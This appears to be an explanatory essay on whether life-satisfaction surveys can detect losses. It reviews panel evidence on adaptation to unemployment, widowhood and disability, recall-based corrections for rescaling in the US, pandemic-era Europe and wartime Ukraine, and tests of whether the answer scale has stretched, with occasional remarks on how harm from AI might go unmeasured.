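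Lottery winners' lasting satisfaction is compatible with the Easterlin paradox, because it may come partly from staying richer than the people around them. The American trial has the same limitation. *Would a universal basic income (UBI) work?* points out that recipients improved their relative status as well as their absolute position, and that three years of payments are not the same as a lifetime guarantee.

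If everyone received $1,000 a month and worked a little less, wages, prices and taxes could also change, and recipients might lose some of the benefit. Vivalt and colleagues say that these effects need further study. The larger Kenyan programme comes closest to measuring them because it was big enough to affect whole local economies, but it gave money only to poorer households and left the rest of the country unchanged.

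Researchers measuring how AI affects wellbeing would face the same problem. Suppose they gave an AI assistant to a random half of a firm's workers, and those workers became more satisfied. The benefit might come from outperforming their colleagues, in which case it would disappear once everyone had the assistant. If AI instead made jobs less secure throughout the economy, both halves of the firm would become less satisfied, and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

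## Studies of setbacks: whether people adapt to losses as they do to gains

Researchers can't randomly make people ill, widowed or unemployed, as they can randomly give people money or houses. To learn how long losses hurt, they use panel surveys to compare people's satisfaction before and after a loss. If people adapted to losses as fully as they adapt to gains, researchers could miss either one equally easily when survey answers stayed steady. The evidence suggests that people adapt this fully to some losses but not to others. On average, widowed Germans recover within about two years, while unemployed German men stay dissatisfied for as long as they have no job.

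### Lottery winners and accident victims

The hedonic treadmill began as a theory about both gains and losses. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) explain in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell based it on research on perception in 1971. A moderate weight feels heavier to someone used to lifting light objects than to someone used to heavy ones. Brickman and Campbell thought people judge their lives the same way, and concluded that the happiest adults would be those who had moderately unhappy childhoods.

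In 1978 Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman tested the theory by comparing lottery winners, people paralysed in accidents and a control group. The accident victims were less happy than the controls, though by less than one might expect. Many later writers cited the study as proof of full recovery. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter, traces the error to an influential 1984 review by the psychologist Ed Diener, which stated that quadriplegics were "no less happy" than normal controls. The gap between accident victims and controls was statistically significant, as Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, but the winners' small advantage was not.

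Taken at face value, the study suggests that the loss affected happiness more than the gain did. But its samples were tiny, most of the prizes were modest, and nobody has replicated it. It also measured happiness only once. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) note in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* that outgoing people may be more likely to do things that lead to spinal injuries. If the victims had been happier than average before their accidents, comparing them with ordinary people would understate how much happiness they lost.

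### Which losses wear off

Clark, Diener and colleagues avoided this problem by using twenty years of a German panel survey, from 1984 to 2003, with more than 130,000 yearly answers from West Germans. They studied six events, including unemployment, widowhood and marriage. For unemployment, they estimated this equation:

*LS*<sub>it</sub> = *α*<sub>i</sub> + *βX*<sub>it</sub> + *θ*<sub>0</sub>*U*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *θ*<sub>5</sub>*U*<sub>5</sub> + error

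*LS* is person *i*'s life satisfaction in year *t*, on a scale from 0 to 10. *α* is that person's usual level, and *X* covers other circumstances, such as income and health. *U*<sub>0</sub> equals 1 if the person has been unemployed for less than a year, *U*<sub>1</sub> equals 1 if they have been unemployed for one to two years, and so on up to five years or more. The *θ* values should all be about equally negative if people don't adapt, and the later ones should be close to zero if people adapt completely.

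The table shows the estimated effect on satisfaction, in points, for each year after the event.

| Event | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.67 | −0.85 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.49 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Widowhood, men | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.09 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Widowhood, women | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.32 |
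| Layoff, men | −0.25 | −0.20 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.06 |
| Layoff, women | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Marriage, men | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| Marriage, women | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |

Widowhood hurts more at first than any other event in the study, but most of the effect is gone after two years. The benefit of marriage fades about as quickly, so adaptation looks roughly symmetrical for these two events. People also recovered from divorce and from being laid off, but not from unemployment, at least for men. The layoff estimates account for whether a person is now working, so this contrast suggests that the lasting harm comes from being without a job rather than from losing one.

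The long-run estimates for unemployment are imprecise because few people in the survey stayed unemployed that long. The men's estimate for five years or more is based on 70 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.90 to −0.14. The women's is based on 33 answers and is consistent with anything from no recovery to full recovery.

The apparent recovery from divorce may be partly due to the method. Men's satisfaction was already 0.25 points below normal three to four years before a divorce and 0.49 points below in the final year. Clark, Diener and colleagues compare the years after a divorce with all the earlier years, including these unhappy ones, which probably makes the recovery look more complete than it was. Lucas (2007), in *Adaptation and the set-point model of subjective well-being*, disagrees about both divorce and the death of a spouse, listing them with unemployment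 and disability among the events associated with lasting changes in happiness.

### Unemployment and poverty

Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004), in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. They found that people who lost their jobs moved back towards their earlier satisfaction but did not fully regain it, even after finding new work. According to Replication Index, later studies with better controls confirmed that satisfaction stays low while people are unemployed, but did not find a lasting effect after they return to work.

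People who find work again provide a useful test of masking. If unemployment had lowered their aspirations or led them to grade their lives more leniently, they should have reported more satisfaction in an ordinary new job than they did before losing the old one, at least for a while. Replication Index reports no such rise, so neither aspiration adaptation nor rescaling seems to have hidden much of the loss from unemployment.

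Researchers disagree about why unemployment hurts for so long. Replication Index finds in German data from 2017 that unemployment lowers satisfaction with household income by about 1 point, and that this drop explains most of its effect on life satisfaction. But the estimates in the table are large even though they hold household income constant. Both findings could be right if unemployed people are less satisfied with the same income, perhaps because they worry about how long it will last. Work also provides status, purpose and a structure for the day.

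Poverty's effect on satisfaction also seems to last. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, studied almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Satisfaction fell when people became poor, and fell further the poorer they were. It showed little sign of recovering while they remained poor, whatever had made them poor.

By contrast, much of the effect of a change in income seemed to fade within four years in the German data of Di Tella and colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that people get used to having more money more easily than to not having enough. The comparison is indirect, because Di Tella and colleagues averaged over rises and falls at all levels of income, and their estimate was imprecise. It could also be that people struggle to adapt to poverty rather than to losses in general, in which case someone who drops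 from a high income to a middling one might adapt well.

### Disability

Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel to study people too disabled to work. They called the disability moderate if the person could still manage daily activities such as housework, dressing and climbing stairs, and severe if the person was unable to do one or more of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction was 5.28 among people without a disability, 4.69 among the moderately disabled and 4.05 among the severely disabled.

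To measure adaptation, they tested whether disability lowered satisfaction less among people who had been disabled longer. They estimate that people recover about 50% of the initial loss in satisfaction after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one. German data gave similar results. They describe the percentages as illustrative, but the pattern suggests that people adapt less to worse losses.

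Richard Lucas used the same British and German surveys and found essentially no adaptation to disability. Oswald and Powdthavee think the statistical method explains the difference, though they can't be certain. They compared each person only with themselves at other times, while Lucas's method also drew on differences between people. Replication Index adds that many of Lucas's subjects were older adults whose health may have been getting steadily worse, which would have given them a growing loss to adapt to.

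Prati and Senik suggest that rescaling could explain even the partial recovery in reported satisfaction. If so, the 30 to 50% figure overstates how far people recover, and surveys hide part of the loss of felt satisfaction as well as the loss of health.

### Recessions and loss aversion

Satisfaction also seems to respond more strongly when an economy shrinks than when it grows. O'Connor describes the usual pattern, in which happiness falls during a recession and recovers gradually with GDP, but does not necessarily keep rising once GDP passes its old peak. Easterlin and Angelescu suggested in 2010 that loss aversion causes this pattern, as part of explaining why happiness moves with GDP over a few years but not over decades. O'Connor cites two later studies in support, by De Neve and colleagues (2018) and by Hovi and Laamanen (2021).

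An invented example shows how this could produce the Easterlin paradox. Suppose that each 1% of growth raises satisfaction by 0.01 points and each 1% fall in GDP lowers it by 0.03. A country grows by 2% a year for nine years, which adds 0.18 points, and then has a recession that cuts GDP by 6%, which removes 0.18 points. The country is then about 12% richer than at the start but no more satisfied.

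This arithmetic treats the recovery after a recession as an ordinary gain, so satisfaction would climb back slowly. But if people compare their income with their highest past income, a recovery makes up for a loss. Satisfaction should then climb back as steeply as it fell and level off once GDP regains its peak, which is closer to the pattern O'Connor describes. Stutzer's finding that Swiss respondents' aspirations rose more readily than they fell also fits this explanation.

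If people kept comparing themselves with their best years during a slow decline, their satisfaction would fall further each year, and surveys would eventually show it. Loss aversion alone would not have this effect. In the earlier example of people who lose 2 units a year, satisfaction settled 4 units below its starting point. If losses counted double, it would settle 8 units below and then stay flat while circumstances kept getting worse.

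Recessions are usually too short to show which version is right. Oswald and Powdthavee cite work by Di Tella, MacCulloch and Oswald, who found that the effects of sudden changes in GDP on national wellbeing seem to wear off eventually.

### When many people lose at once

Most of the evidence so far suggests that losses are harder to hide than gains, but people may mind a loss less when those around them share it. Andrew Clark, who also co-wrote the panel studies above, found in *Unemployment as a social norm* (2003) that unemployment hurts people less where it is common.

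A plausible reason is that joblessness lowers people's status, but lowers it less when many others are out of work too. Replication Index compares unemployed people with retired people, who also have no job but don't lose status in the same way, and whose purchasing power falls only a little. If status explains much of the harm, each person put out of work by AI would be hurt more if only a few people lost their jobs than if millions did, though the total harm would probably still be greater if millions did.

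National averages would make such a harm even harder to see. Suppose unemployment rose from 5% to 15% of adults, and each unemployed person lost 0.76 points of satisfaction, as German men do in their first year. Average satisfaction would fall by less than 0.08 points. If the loss per person shrank to 0.5 points as unemployment became common, the average would fall by only about 0.04. Both falls are well within the range of chance variation between Gallup surveys, so even a severe harm that lasts for years could go undetected in national data.

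However, unemployment also affects people who still have jobs. In the year before they became unemployed, German men were already 0.27 points less satisfied than usual. They may have seen it coming, or their work may have been getting worse. If AI made most workers fear for their jobs, average satisfaction could fall much further than it would from unemployment alone. Such fear may partly explain why satisfaction fell so clearly in China in the 1990s. But average reported satisfaction barely moved in many countries during the pandemic, or in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, as a later section discusses.

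### Slow losses

Nearly all of these losses happen on a known date, so researchers can align data from a few hundred widows by the year their husbands died and see an effect that would be invisible in a national average. Slow losses of income, friendship or influence have no such date, and few studies have examined them.

The years before a divorce come close to a gradual setback. Men's life satisfaction was 0.25 points below normal three to four years beforehand, then 0.34, 0.42 and 0.49 below as the divorce approached. So life satisfaction can reflect a gradual decline, at least over four years and in something as important as a marriage. But researchers found this pattern only because they knew afterwards who had divorced.

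Housing gives a less encouraging result. Nakazato and Schimmack followed Germans from five years before they moved house to five years after. According to Replication Index, people tended to move after they had become less satisfied with their homes, yet their overall life satisfaction hardly changed before or after the move. Asking only about life as a whole would have missed their growing dissatisfaction with their homes. This suggests that surveys meant to detect slow harm from AI should also ask separately about work, friendships and control over one's life.

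Progressive illness may be the clearest case of a slow loss. Replication Index suggests that a young person who loses a leg may adapt well with good care, but that an older person with worsening multiple sclerosis is unlikely to adapt. This is a reasonable expectation rather than a measured result, and it would be hard to test. If such a patient's satisfaction drops by one point and stays there while the illness gets worse, the patient might not be adapting at all, or might be continually adapting to a growing loss. Researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring health as well as satisfaction. Long unemployment raises the same problem if people's savings and contacts run down over the years.

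Some evidence supports the earlier suggestion that new generations may start out with lower aspirations after a long decline. Replication Index describes a study by Bogart (2014), which found that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who had acquired one. Satisfaction depended on whether a person had ever lived without the disability, not on how long they had had it, and people with an acquired disability had not caught up even after decades. The study compared different people, so other differences between them could have played a part. But if the same holds for other losses, reported satisfaction could fall while a generation is losing something and then rise again among their children, who never had it.

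## Recalled satisfaction: hidden gains in the United States, hidden losses in pandemic and war

If people's use of the answer scale changes over time, they may score the same year of their lives differently depending on when someone asks. Prati and Senik use such differences to estimate how satisfied people felt in the past. They find a large hidden rise in satisfaction in the United States since 1959, and hidden falls in Germany and France during the pandemic and in Ukraine during the war. This is the most direct evidence that survey answers can hide both gains and losses in felt satisfaction, but it depends on how well people remember their earlier lives.

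### Two ratings of the same year

The method needs a survey that asks people how satisfied they are now and how satisfied they were some years ago. Cantril asked both questions in 1959, using his ladder, and Gallup repeated them in the United States until 2008. In 1964 Americans rated their present lives at 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier at 5.92. But in 1959 Americans had rated their lives at 6.58. Different people answered the two surveys, but both samples represented the whole country, so 5.92 and 6.58 are both average ratings of Americans' lives in 1959.

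Poor memory could explain part of the gap. To find out how much, Prati and Senik surveyed about 1,600 Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart. In the second survey, they asked people to rate their lives as they had been two weeks earlier. The meaning of the scale can hardly have changed in two weeks, yet the recalled ratings were 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Prati and Senik therefore add 0.12 to every recalled score and attribute the rest of the gap to rescaling.

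Prati and Senik consider two kinds of rescaling. When the scale shifts, the worst and best possible lives that people imagine improve by the same number of points. When it stretches, the worst possible life stays the same and only the best one improves. Prati and Senik cannot tell from the averages alone how much of each took place, so they calculate one version with only shifting and another with only stretching.

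For 1959 to 1964, the first step is to correct the recalled score, which gives 5.92 + 0.12 = 6.04. Americans in 1964 therefore gave 6.04 to a level of satisfaction that Americans in 1959 had called 6.58. The two versions then convert the 1964 score of 6.81 to the 1959 scale:

Shift: 6.58 − 6.04 = 0.54, and 6.81 + 0.54 = 7.35

Stretch: 6.58 / 6.04 = 1.089, and 6.81 × 1.089 = 7.42

Reported satisfaction rose by 0.23 points over the five years, while corrected satisfaction rose by 0.77 or 0.84. With *R* for the recalled score, *m* for the memory error and *h* for felt satisfaction, the general formulas are:

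Shift: *h*<sub>t</sub> = *h*<sub>t−1</sub> + (*LS*<sub>t</sub> − *R*<sub>t</sub> − *m*)

Stretch: *h*<sub>t</sub> = *h*<sub>t−1</sub> × *LS*<sub>t</sub> / (*R*<sub>t</sub> + *m*)

In the main text of the paper, the shift formula adds the memory error instead of subtracting it, which appears to be a misprint. People remember the past as worse than they rated it at the time, so the correction should make the estimated improvement smaller, as it does in the stretch formula. Adding the error would give 7.59 for 1964 instead of 7.35. The formula has a minus sign in the appendix, where it is derived, and in Prati and Senik's slides from 2024, and the published results match the version with the minus sign.

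In the shift version, the corrected change is the present score minus the recalled score and the memory error, which gives a rise of 0.77 (6.81 − 5.92 − 0.12). This calculation doesn't use the 1959 survey, which shows only how much of the change is missing from the ordinary answers. The method therefore assumes that people can judge how much more or less satisfied they are than they used to be.

### The United States from 1959 to 2008

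Prati and Senik grouped 19 American surveys into ten five-year periods and repeated the calculation nine times, adding each change to the running total. The table shows the results on the 1959 scale. Corrected scores can exceed 10 because life in later years could be more satisfying than the best life people imagined in 1959.

| Period | Reported satisfaction | Corrected, shift | Corrected, stretch | GDP per head (1959–63 = 1) |
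|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–63 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 1.0 |
| 1974–78 | 6.56 | 9.02 | 9.75 | 1.5 |
| 1989–93 | 6.49 | 10.45 | 12.23 | 2.0 |
| 2004–08 | 7.11 | 12.68 | 17.21 | 2.7 |

Felt satisfaction roughly doubled in the shift version and rose about 2.5 times in the stretch version. If either is right, Americans gained a lot from growth, and the answer scale explains why the American series is flat.

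An increase this large is hard to believe. Someone in 2008 who felt as satisfied as the average American in 1959 would have rated their life 2.7 out of 10 in the stretch version and 1 in the shift version. Prati and Senik do not conclude that American happiness more than doubled. They consider their correction an extreme assumption, because it rules out adaptation, and the ordinary answers extreme in the other direction. They think the truth probably lies between the two.

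Small errors also build up, because each period's result starts from the one before. For the 1998 survey, only averages survive, and the published table gives a present score of 7.10, a recalled score of 5.70 and a difference of 0.40, but those scores differ by 1.40. If the difference is right and one of the scores is wrong, the final result falls by a full point in the shift version, to about 11.7, and by about 2.5 points in the stretch version. Satisfaction would still have risen a lot, but correcting one number would have changed the final result by more than reported satisfaction changed over the whole period.

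In an appendix, Prati and Senik try to estimate shifting and stretching together by also using the spread of people's answers. Felt satisfaction rises almost threefold in this version, but it requires a further assumption about how much memory errors vary from person to person. Under their preferred assumption, the scale stretched by 16% between the first two periods. With half as much variation it shrank by 1%, and with 50% more it stretched by 45%. They rely on the simpler versions because the results are so sensitive to this assumption.

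They also asked Americans directly whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over the past five years. It had risen for 42%, fallen for 20% and stayed the same for 38%. About half said their idea of the worst possible life had not changed. These answers fit stretching better than shifting. But the question about the best life gave the example of someone who now wanted a higher income, which may have encouraged people to say their own standards had risen.

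### Is the memory error really 0.12 points?

A constant memory error matters more than random errors because it affects every step in the same direction. Each extra 0.1 points of error lowers the final American score by 0.9 points in the shift version. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6, five times their estimate. At 0.6, the final score would be about 8.4 in the shift version and 8.7 in the stretch version, a rise of about 2 points over 45 years. At 0.74, the shift correction would disappear.

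The estimate of 0.12 is fairly precise for a gap of two weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.17. An unpublished dataset from several Western countries gives 0.13. In South Africa the error was about 0.45, so Prati and Senik advise against using 0.12 outside Western countries.

But the American calculation applies an error measured over two weeks to memories of five years earlier. Prati and Senik assume that people's memories become less precise with time but not more biased. To test this, they asked 557 British people to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and found about the same average error for both years. Income is a poor stand-in for satisfaction, though, because people can work out a past income from their job or payslips. If people believe that life generally gets better, they may underrate a distant year by more than a recent one, and Prati and Senik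 would then mistake the extra error for rescaling.

People's present mood may also affect what they remember. According to *Alberto Prati*, a seminar announcement from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, more than 27,000 Britons said each year for 12 years whether they were more, less or equally satisfied compared with the year before. Their answers often contradicted their yearly satisfaction scores, partly because of recall biases. The correction will exaggerate losses if unhappy people remember the past as better than it was, and exaggerate gains if happy people remember it as worse.

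### Easterlin's rival explanation

Even if people remembered the past perfectly, their answers would not show whether they now use the satisfaction scale differently, because they may be judging their old circumstances by their new aspirations, as Easterlin thought.

Suppose a woman's income and aspirations are both 100 in 1959 and both 120 in 1964. If she is on a hedonic treadmill, she feels equally satisfied in both years. When asked in 1964 how satisfied she was in 1959, she compares her old income of 100 with her new aspirations of 120 and gives 1959 a low score. Prati and Senik would conclude that her felt satisfaction had risen, although it had not changed.

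The same thing can happen with a loss. If her income and aspirations both fell from 100 to 80, she would feel as satisfied as before but would rate her earlier life above her present one. The correction would then show a loss of felt satisfaction when she had lost only income.

If Easterlin was right, the recalled scores reveal changes in circumstances that people have adapted to, and if Prati and Senik are right, they also reveal changes in felt satisfaction. Either way, they would help detect slow harm from AI, provided people remember their earlier lives accurately.

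### The pandemic in Germany and France

In 2020, reported satisfaction was as high as in 2017–2019, or higher, in 75% of the countries surveyed, according to World Happiness Report figures cited by Prati and Senik. Yet anxiety and depression disorders rose by about 25% worldwide during the pandemic. Easterlin and O'Connor have suggested that the timing of the surveys explains the stable answers in Europe, while Prati and Senik suggest that under lockdown people lowered their idea of the best possible life.

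In Germany, average satisfaction rose slightly, from 7.61 in 2019 to 7.69 in 2020. But when participants in a German panel survey looked back in 2022 and rated each of the previous years, they gave 2019 a score of 7.17 and 2020 only 6.58, a fall of about 0.6 points. Memory error does not affect this recalled fall if the error is the same for both years. However, by 2022 everyone knew 2020 as the year of the pandemic, and some participants may have rated it by its reputation.

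French data provide a better test because a quarterly survey asked people during the pandemic about the year before. The table shows the French and Ukrainian results, with the first American step for comparison.

| Country and years | First year, as reported then | First year, as recalled later | Second year, as reported then | Corrected change, shift | Corrected change, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
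| United States, 1959–1964 | 6.58 | 5.92 | 6.81 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| France, 2019–2020 | 6.60 | 6.72 | 6.72 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| France, 2020–2021 | 6.72 | 5.96 | 6.55 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Ukraine, 2018–2023 | 4.66 | 6.56 | 4.67 | −2.0 | −1.4 |

In 2020 the French gave the same average score to their present lives and to the previous year. The fall of 0.12 points appears only after correcting for the memory error. From 2016 to 2019 people had rated the present about 0.2 points higher than the year before. That improvement disappeared in 2020, which is a weaker sign of harm.

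The results for 2021 are a bigger problem. By then the French rated 2020 at 5.96, down from the 6.72 they had given it at the time. The method treats this as a sharp recovery that left people about 0.4 points more satisfied in 2021 than in 2019, before the pandemic. It seems more likely that they remembered 2020 as worse than it had felt. The German scores could contain the same error, since participants gave them two years after the event. The increase in mental illness suggests that the pandemic did make people feel worse, but the recalled scores do not reliably show how much.

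### The war in Ukraine

Ukrainians rated their lives at 4.66 on average in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, the second year of the full-scale Russian invasion. But in 2023 they rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56. With the correction, felt satisfaction fell by 2.0 points in the shift version and 1.4 in the stretch version.

The ordinary answers captured more of this than the comparison with 2018 suggests. Evans, in *Hope Remains Despite Emotional, Economic Strain in Ukraine*, reports that Gallup's average had risen to 5.3 by 2021, fell to 4.6 in 2022 after the invasion, and was 4.7 in 2023. So Ukrainians' answers reflected the war, though perhaps not its full effect. They look flat only because satisfaction had risen between 2018 and 2021.

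Answers to Gallup's questions about feelings support the idea that ladder scores missed some of the harm. In 2023, 53% of Ukrainians said they had worried a lot the day before, compared with less than 40% in every year from 2006 to 2021. Ukrainians were therefore more worried than in 2018 but gave their lives the same score. This is hard to explain if they had adapted to the war and felt as well as before. Rescaling explains it better, although people can worry more without becoming less satisfied with their lives.

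War may also distort memory. Evans reports that Ukrainians expected to rate their lives at 7.7 in five years, about 3 points above their current rating, whereas before the war they had expected only a slight improvement. They may have idealised life before the war as well as life after it. If they overrated their lives in 2018 when looking back, the true fall was smaller than the corrected estimate.

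The survey also left out some of the people most affected. According to Gallup's *Ukraine 2023 Technical Document* (2023), interviewers reached 1,000 people by mobile phone between 27 July and 3 August 2023. They could not reach some occupied areas, where about 10% of the population lived, and only 9% of the people they tried to interview took part. Of those who did, 56% had completed higher education, compared with 15% of the population. Gallup adjusted for this, but used population figures from January 2022, before the invasion drove people from their homes.

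Coverage changed during the war too. In Diplomatic Courier's *Ukraine Speaks*, Gallup staff explain that in 2022 they could still phone people in areas that Russia had seized that year, but not in Crimea and other areas under Russian control since 2014. PONARS Eurasia's *How Reliable Are Polls in Wartime Ukraine?* describes an October 2022 phone survey by another pollster that reached just under 20% of the people interviewed in 2019 and left out Ukrainians who had gone abroad.

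These gaps make the comparison with 2018 less reliable. If the people Gallup reached in 2023 had been more satisfied than average before the war, part of the difference between 4.66 and 6.56 would reflect who answered rather than how they used the scale. The 2.0-point fall in the shift version would still hold for those people, because it rests entirely on their own comparison of the two years. People in occupied areas probably suffered more, so the average loss among all Ukrainians may have been larger.

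### Does the correction fit what happens in people's lives?

Prati and Senik also tested whether corrected changes in satisfaction fit events in people's lives better than reported changes do. Their largest dataset is a German panel from the 1980s, which asked people each year how satisfied they were and how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Income and events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1% of the variation in reported changes, compared with 1.5% of the variation in corrected changes in the stretch version and 2.2% in the shift version. In a British online panel of 990 people, the share explained rose from 2.8% for reported changes to at least 10% for corrected changes.

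However, the loss from becoming unemployed was smaller in the corrected series. The table shows the estimated changes in points and the number of times each event occurred.

| Event in the German panel | Cases | Reported | Corrected, shift | Corrected, stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming unemployed | 682 | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.50 |
| Leaving unemployment | 283 | +0.92 | +1.04 | +1.92 |
| Marriage | 434 | +0.21 | +0.39 | +0.62 |
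| Birth of a child | 936 | −0.15 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Death of a spouse | 70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.04 |

If people graded their lives more leniently after losing a job, the correction should have revealed a larger loss. The results for widowhood are no clearer, because one version of the correction increases the loss and the other almost removes it. The correction seems much better at finding hidden gains than hidden losses. The pattern is similar in the British panel, where the correction raised the benefit of paying off a debt from 0.9 points to more than 3 on a scale from 0 to 100, but reduced the harm of taking on a debt from 3.3 points to less than 2.

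Prati and Senik's estimation method may explain part of this pattern. Their equation has no constant term, so it compares the change in satisfaction after each event with zero, when it should compare it with the change among people who did not go through the event. If people generally rate the past lower than the present, corrected satisfaction rises for everyone, which makes gains look too large and losses too small.

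The estimates are consistent with this. When Prati and Senik double the assumed memory error from 0.12 to 0.24, the loss from unemployment in the shift version grows from 0.74 to 0.85, almost as much as the error. But subtracting the same amount from everyone's change should not affect the difference between people who lost their jobs and people who kept them. The German results are therefore weak evidence on whether surveys hide losses. The finding that children make people happier is fragile for the same reason. It disappears with a memory error of 0.24 and reverses with one of 0.6.

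In the British panel, Prati and Senik also asked people whether they were more or less satisfied than a year ago. People's answers correlated at 0.34 with reported changes and at 0.53 to 0.60 with corrected ones. The higher correlation is weaker evidence for the correction than it looks, because respondents compared the two years and gave their recalled score in the same interview. Anyone who wrongly remembered the past as worse would have made the same mistake in both answers.

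Predicting later events is a stronger test. In the German panel, corrected changes predicted marriages and births in the following year better than reported changes did, and predicted who would leave unemployment about as well. Neither predicted whether a landlord would end someone's tenancy, which should not depend on the tenant's satisfaction, but there were only 53 such cases.

People's recalled scores therefore contain real information about how their lives are going, but that doesn't show that the answer scale has moved. Under Easterlin's explanation, recalled scores reflect changes in circumstances, so they should also fit life events and predict marriages. Prati and Senik asked people twice, two weeks apart, to score their lives as they were five years earlier, and the average score was almost the same. That doesn't help much either, because people could have made the same mistake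 both times.

Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, had already used people's memories to correct for rescaling. The method uses whether people say they are more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year ago, so it does not need a recalled score. Kaiser found that people's use of the scale tends to move in the same direction as their satisfaction, especially after they lose a job or a spouse, so their answers understate the loss. But the correction rarely changed whether an event appeared to help or harm people, or whether its effect was statistically significant.

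Kaiser's findings on unemployment conflict with the German results. Replication Index's evidence on people who return to work also suggests that rescaling hides little of the loss from unemployment. Rescaling may well hide part of a large shared loss, as it seems to have done in Ukraine, but the evidence that it hides much of an individual setback is weak.

Slow losses would be harder to detect than losses from a war. Suppose AI lowered people's felt satisfaction by 0.1 points a year, and surveys asked them each year about the year before. With accurate memory, they would rate the previous year 0.1 points higher than the present. But the memory error would lower the recalled score by 0.12 points, so they would rate the previous year 0.02 points lower, and life would appear to be getting slightly better. To measure the true decline, a researcher would need to know the memory error to within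 a few hundredths of a point.

Asking about five years earlier would make the decline easier to see. The loss would have grown to 0.5 points, while the memory error would still be 0.12 if it is constant.

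## Other checks on whether the answer scale has moved

To avoid relying on people's memories, researchers can check whether people now give a different score to something that should have stayed the same, such as the pain of losing a partner or the darkness of a grey circle. The results conflict. In Germany, life events now change satisfaction scores by less than they did in the early 1990s, which we would expect if the scale had stretched. But people's behaviour and daily feelings show little sign that the scale has moved.

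### Life events on a stretched ruler

In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) compares the answer scale to a ruler. If the ruler stretches, the same object covers fewer marks. Likewise, if the answer scale has stretched, losing a job should lower reported satisfaction by fewer points than it used to, even if it hurts just as much.

Prati and Senik's formula, in which *k* is the shift and *d* the stretch, shows why. If an event changes felt satisfaction from *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>2</sub>, reported satisfaction changes by:

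(*h*<sub>2</sub> − *k*) / *d* − (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *k*) / *d* = (*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>) / *d*

The shift cancels out, so this method can detect only stretching. If the true effect stays constant while the measured effect falls to 65% of its original size, the scale must have stretched by a factor of 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54.

Harrison used about 650,000 answers given to the German panel survey between 1991 and 2022. Harrison kept five of 13 candidate events, choosing those that the survey had covered from the start and that clearly affected satisfaction throughout: unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, a new relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison compared people who had just gone through it with people who could have gone through it but had not.

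Three of the five effects weakened. The loss from unemployment shrank from roughly 0.6 points to 0.3, and the benefit of moving in with a partner also fell. The effect of a new relationship seemed to weaken too, but the evidence for this was weaker. Separation hurt about as much as before, and the estimated effect of a partner's death grew by 17%.

To combine these results, Harrison set each event's initial effect to 1 and gave more weight to the more precise estimates. The average effect fell by about 35%. This average depends mostly on the three events that weakened, which carry 78% of the weight. The fall became statistically significant only in 2015–2019, more than twenty years after the data begin, so this test is too slow to show whether the scale had moved during the first few years of widespread AI.

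The death of a partner is arguably the best event for this test, because there is no obvious reason it should hurt less than it did thirty years ago. Harrison thinks there were too few cases to reveal a decline. Given the standard error, the effect in 2020–2022 could have been anywhere from 37% smaller to 72% larger than in the early 1990s, a range that only just includes the average fall of 35%.

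### Whether the events themselves hurt less

These events may now affect people less, in which case the scale need not have stretched. Unemployment, for example, may carry less stigma. Harrison allowed each event's effect to vary with the person's age and with how common the event was in their region and age group, and the average effect still fell. But stigma can weaken across a whole country without any change in local unemployment, so this adjustment deals with only part of the problem.

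People might also have become used to events they had been through before. But the decline persisted when Harrison counted only the first time each event happened to someone. When Harrison instead excluded people who had already experienced an event, the average effect fell by only about 20%.

Harrison could not test whether better psychological support or the faster pace of modern life had made people less sensitive to events, and considers such explanations ad hoc, but they could still be true. People may also adapt to events faster than they used to, which would reduce the measured effect because the event can happen months before the interview.

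Higher incomes could also explain the decline, since savings help people cope with losing a job. But the decline was as large or larger when Harrison allowed the effects to vary with income. That counts against this explanation, but it is also a problem for rescaling, because rising living standards are the usual reason for expecting people's idea of the best life to improve. Adjusting for the incomes people compare themselves with also made no difference. Harrison accepts that if the scale has stretched, rising material aspirations do not seem to be the cause.

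The calculation also assumes that the steps on the scale are evenly spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, found experimentally that the steps are slightly uneven. They then replicated more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Slight unevenness rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but it made the relative sizes of effects unreliable. Harrison replies that uneven steps alone would not make effects shrink over time unless the steps had changed or people had become happier. But if people who lose their jobs now start from a different part of the scale than those who lost theirs in the 1990s, the same loss could produce a different change in score.

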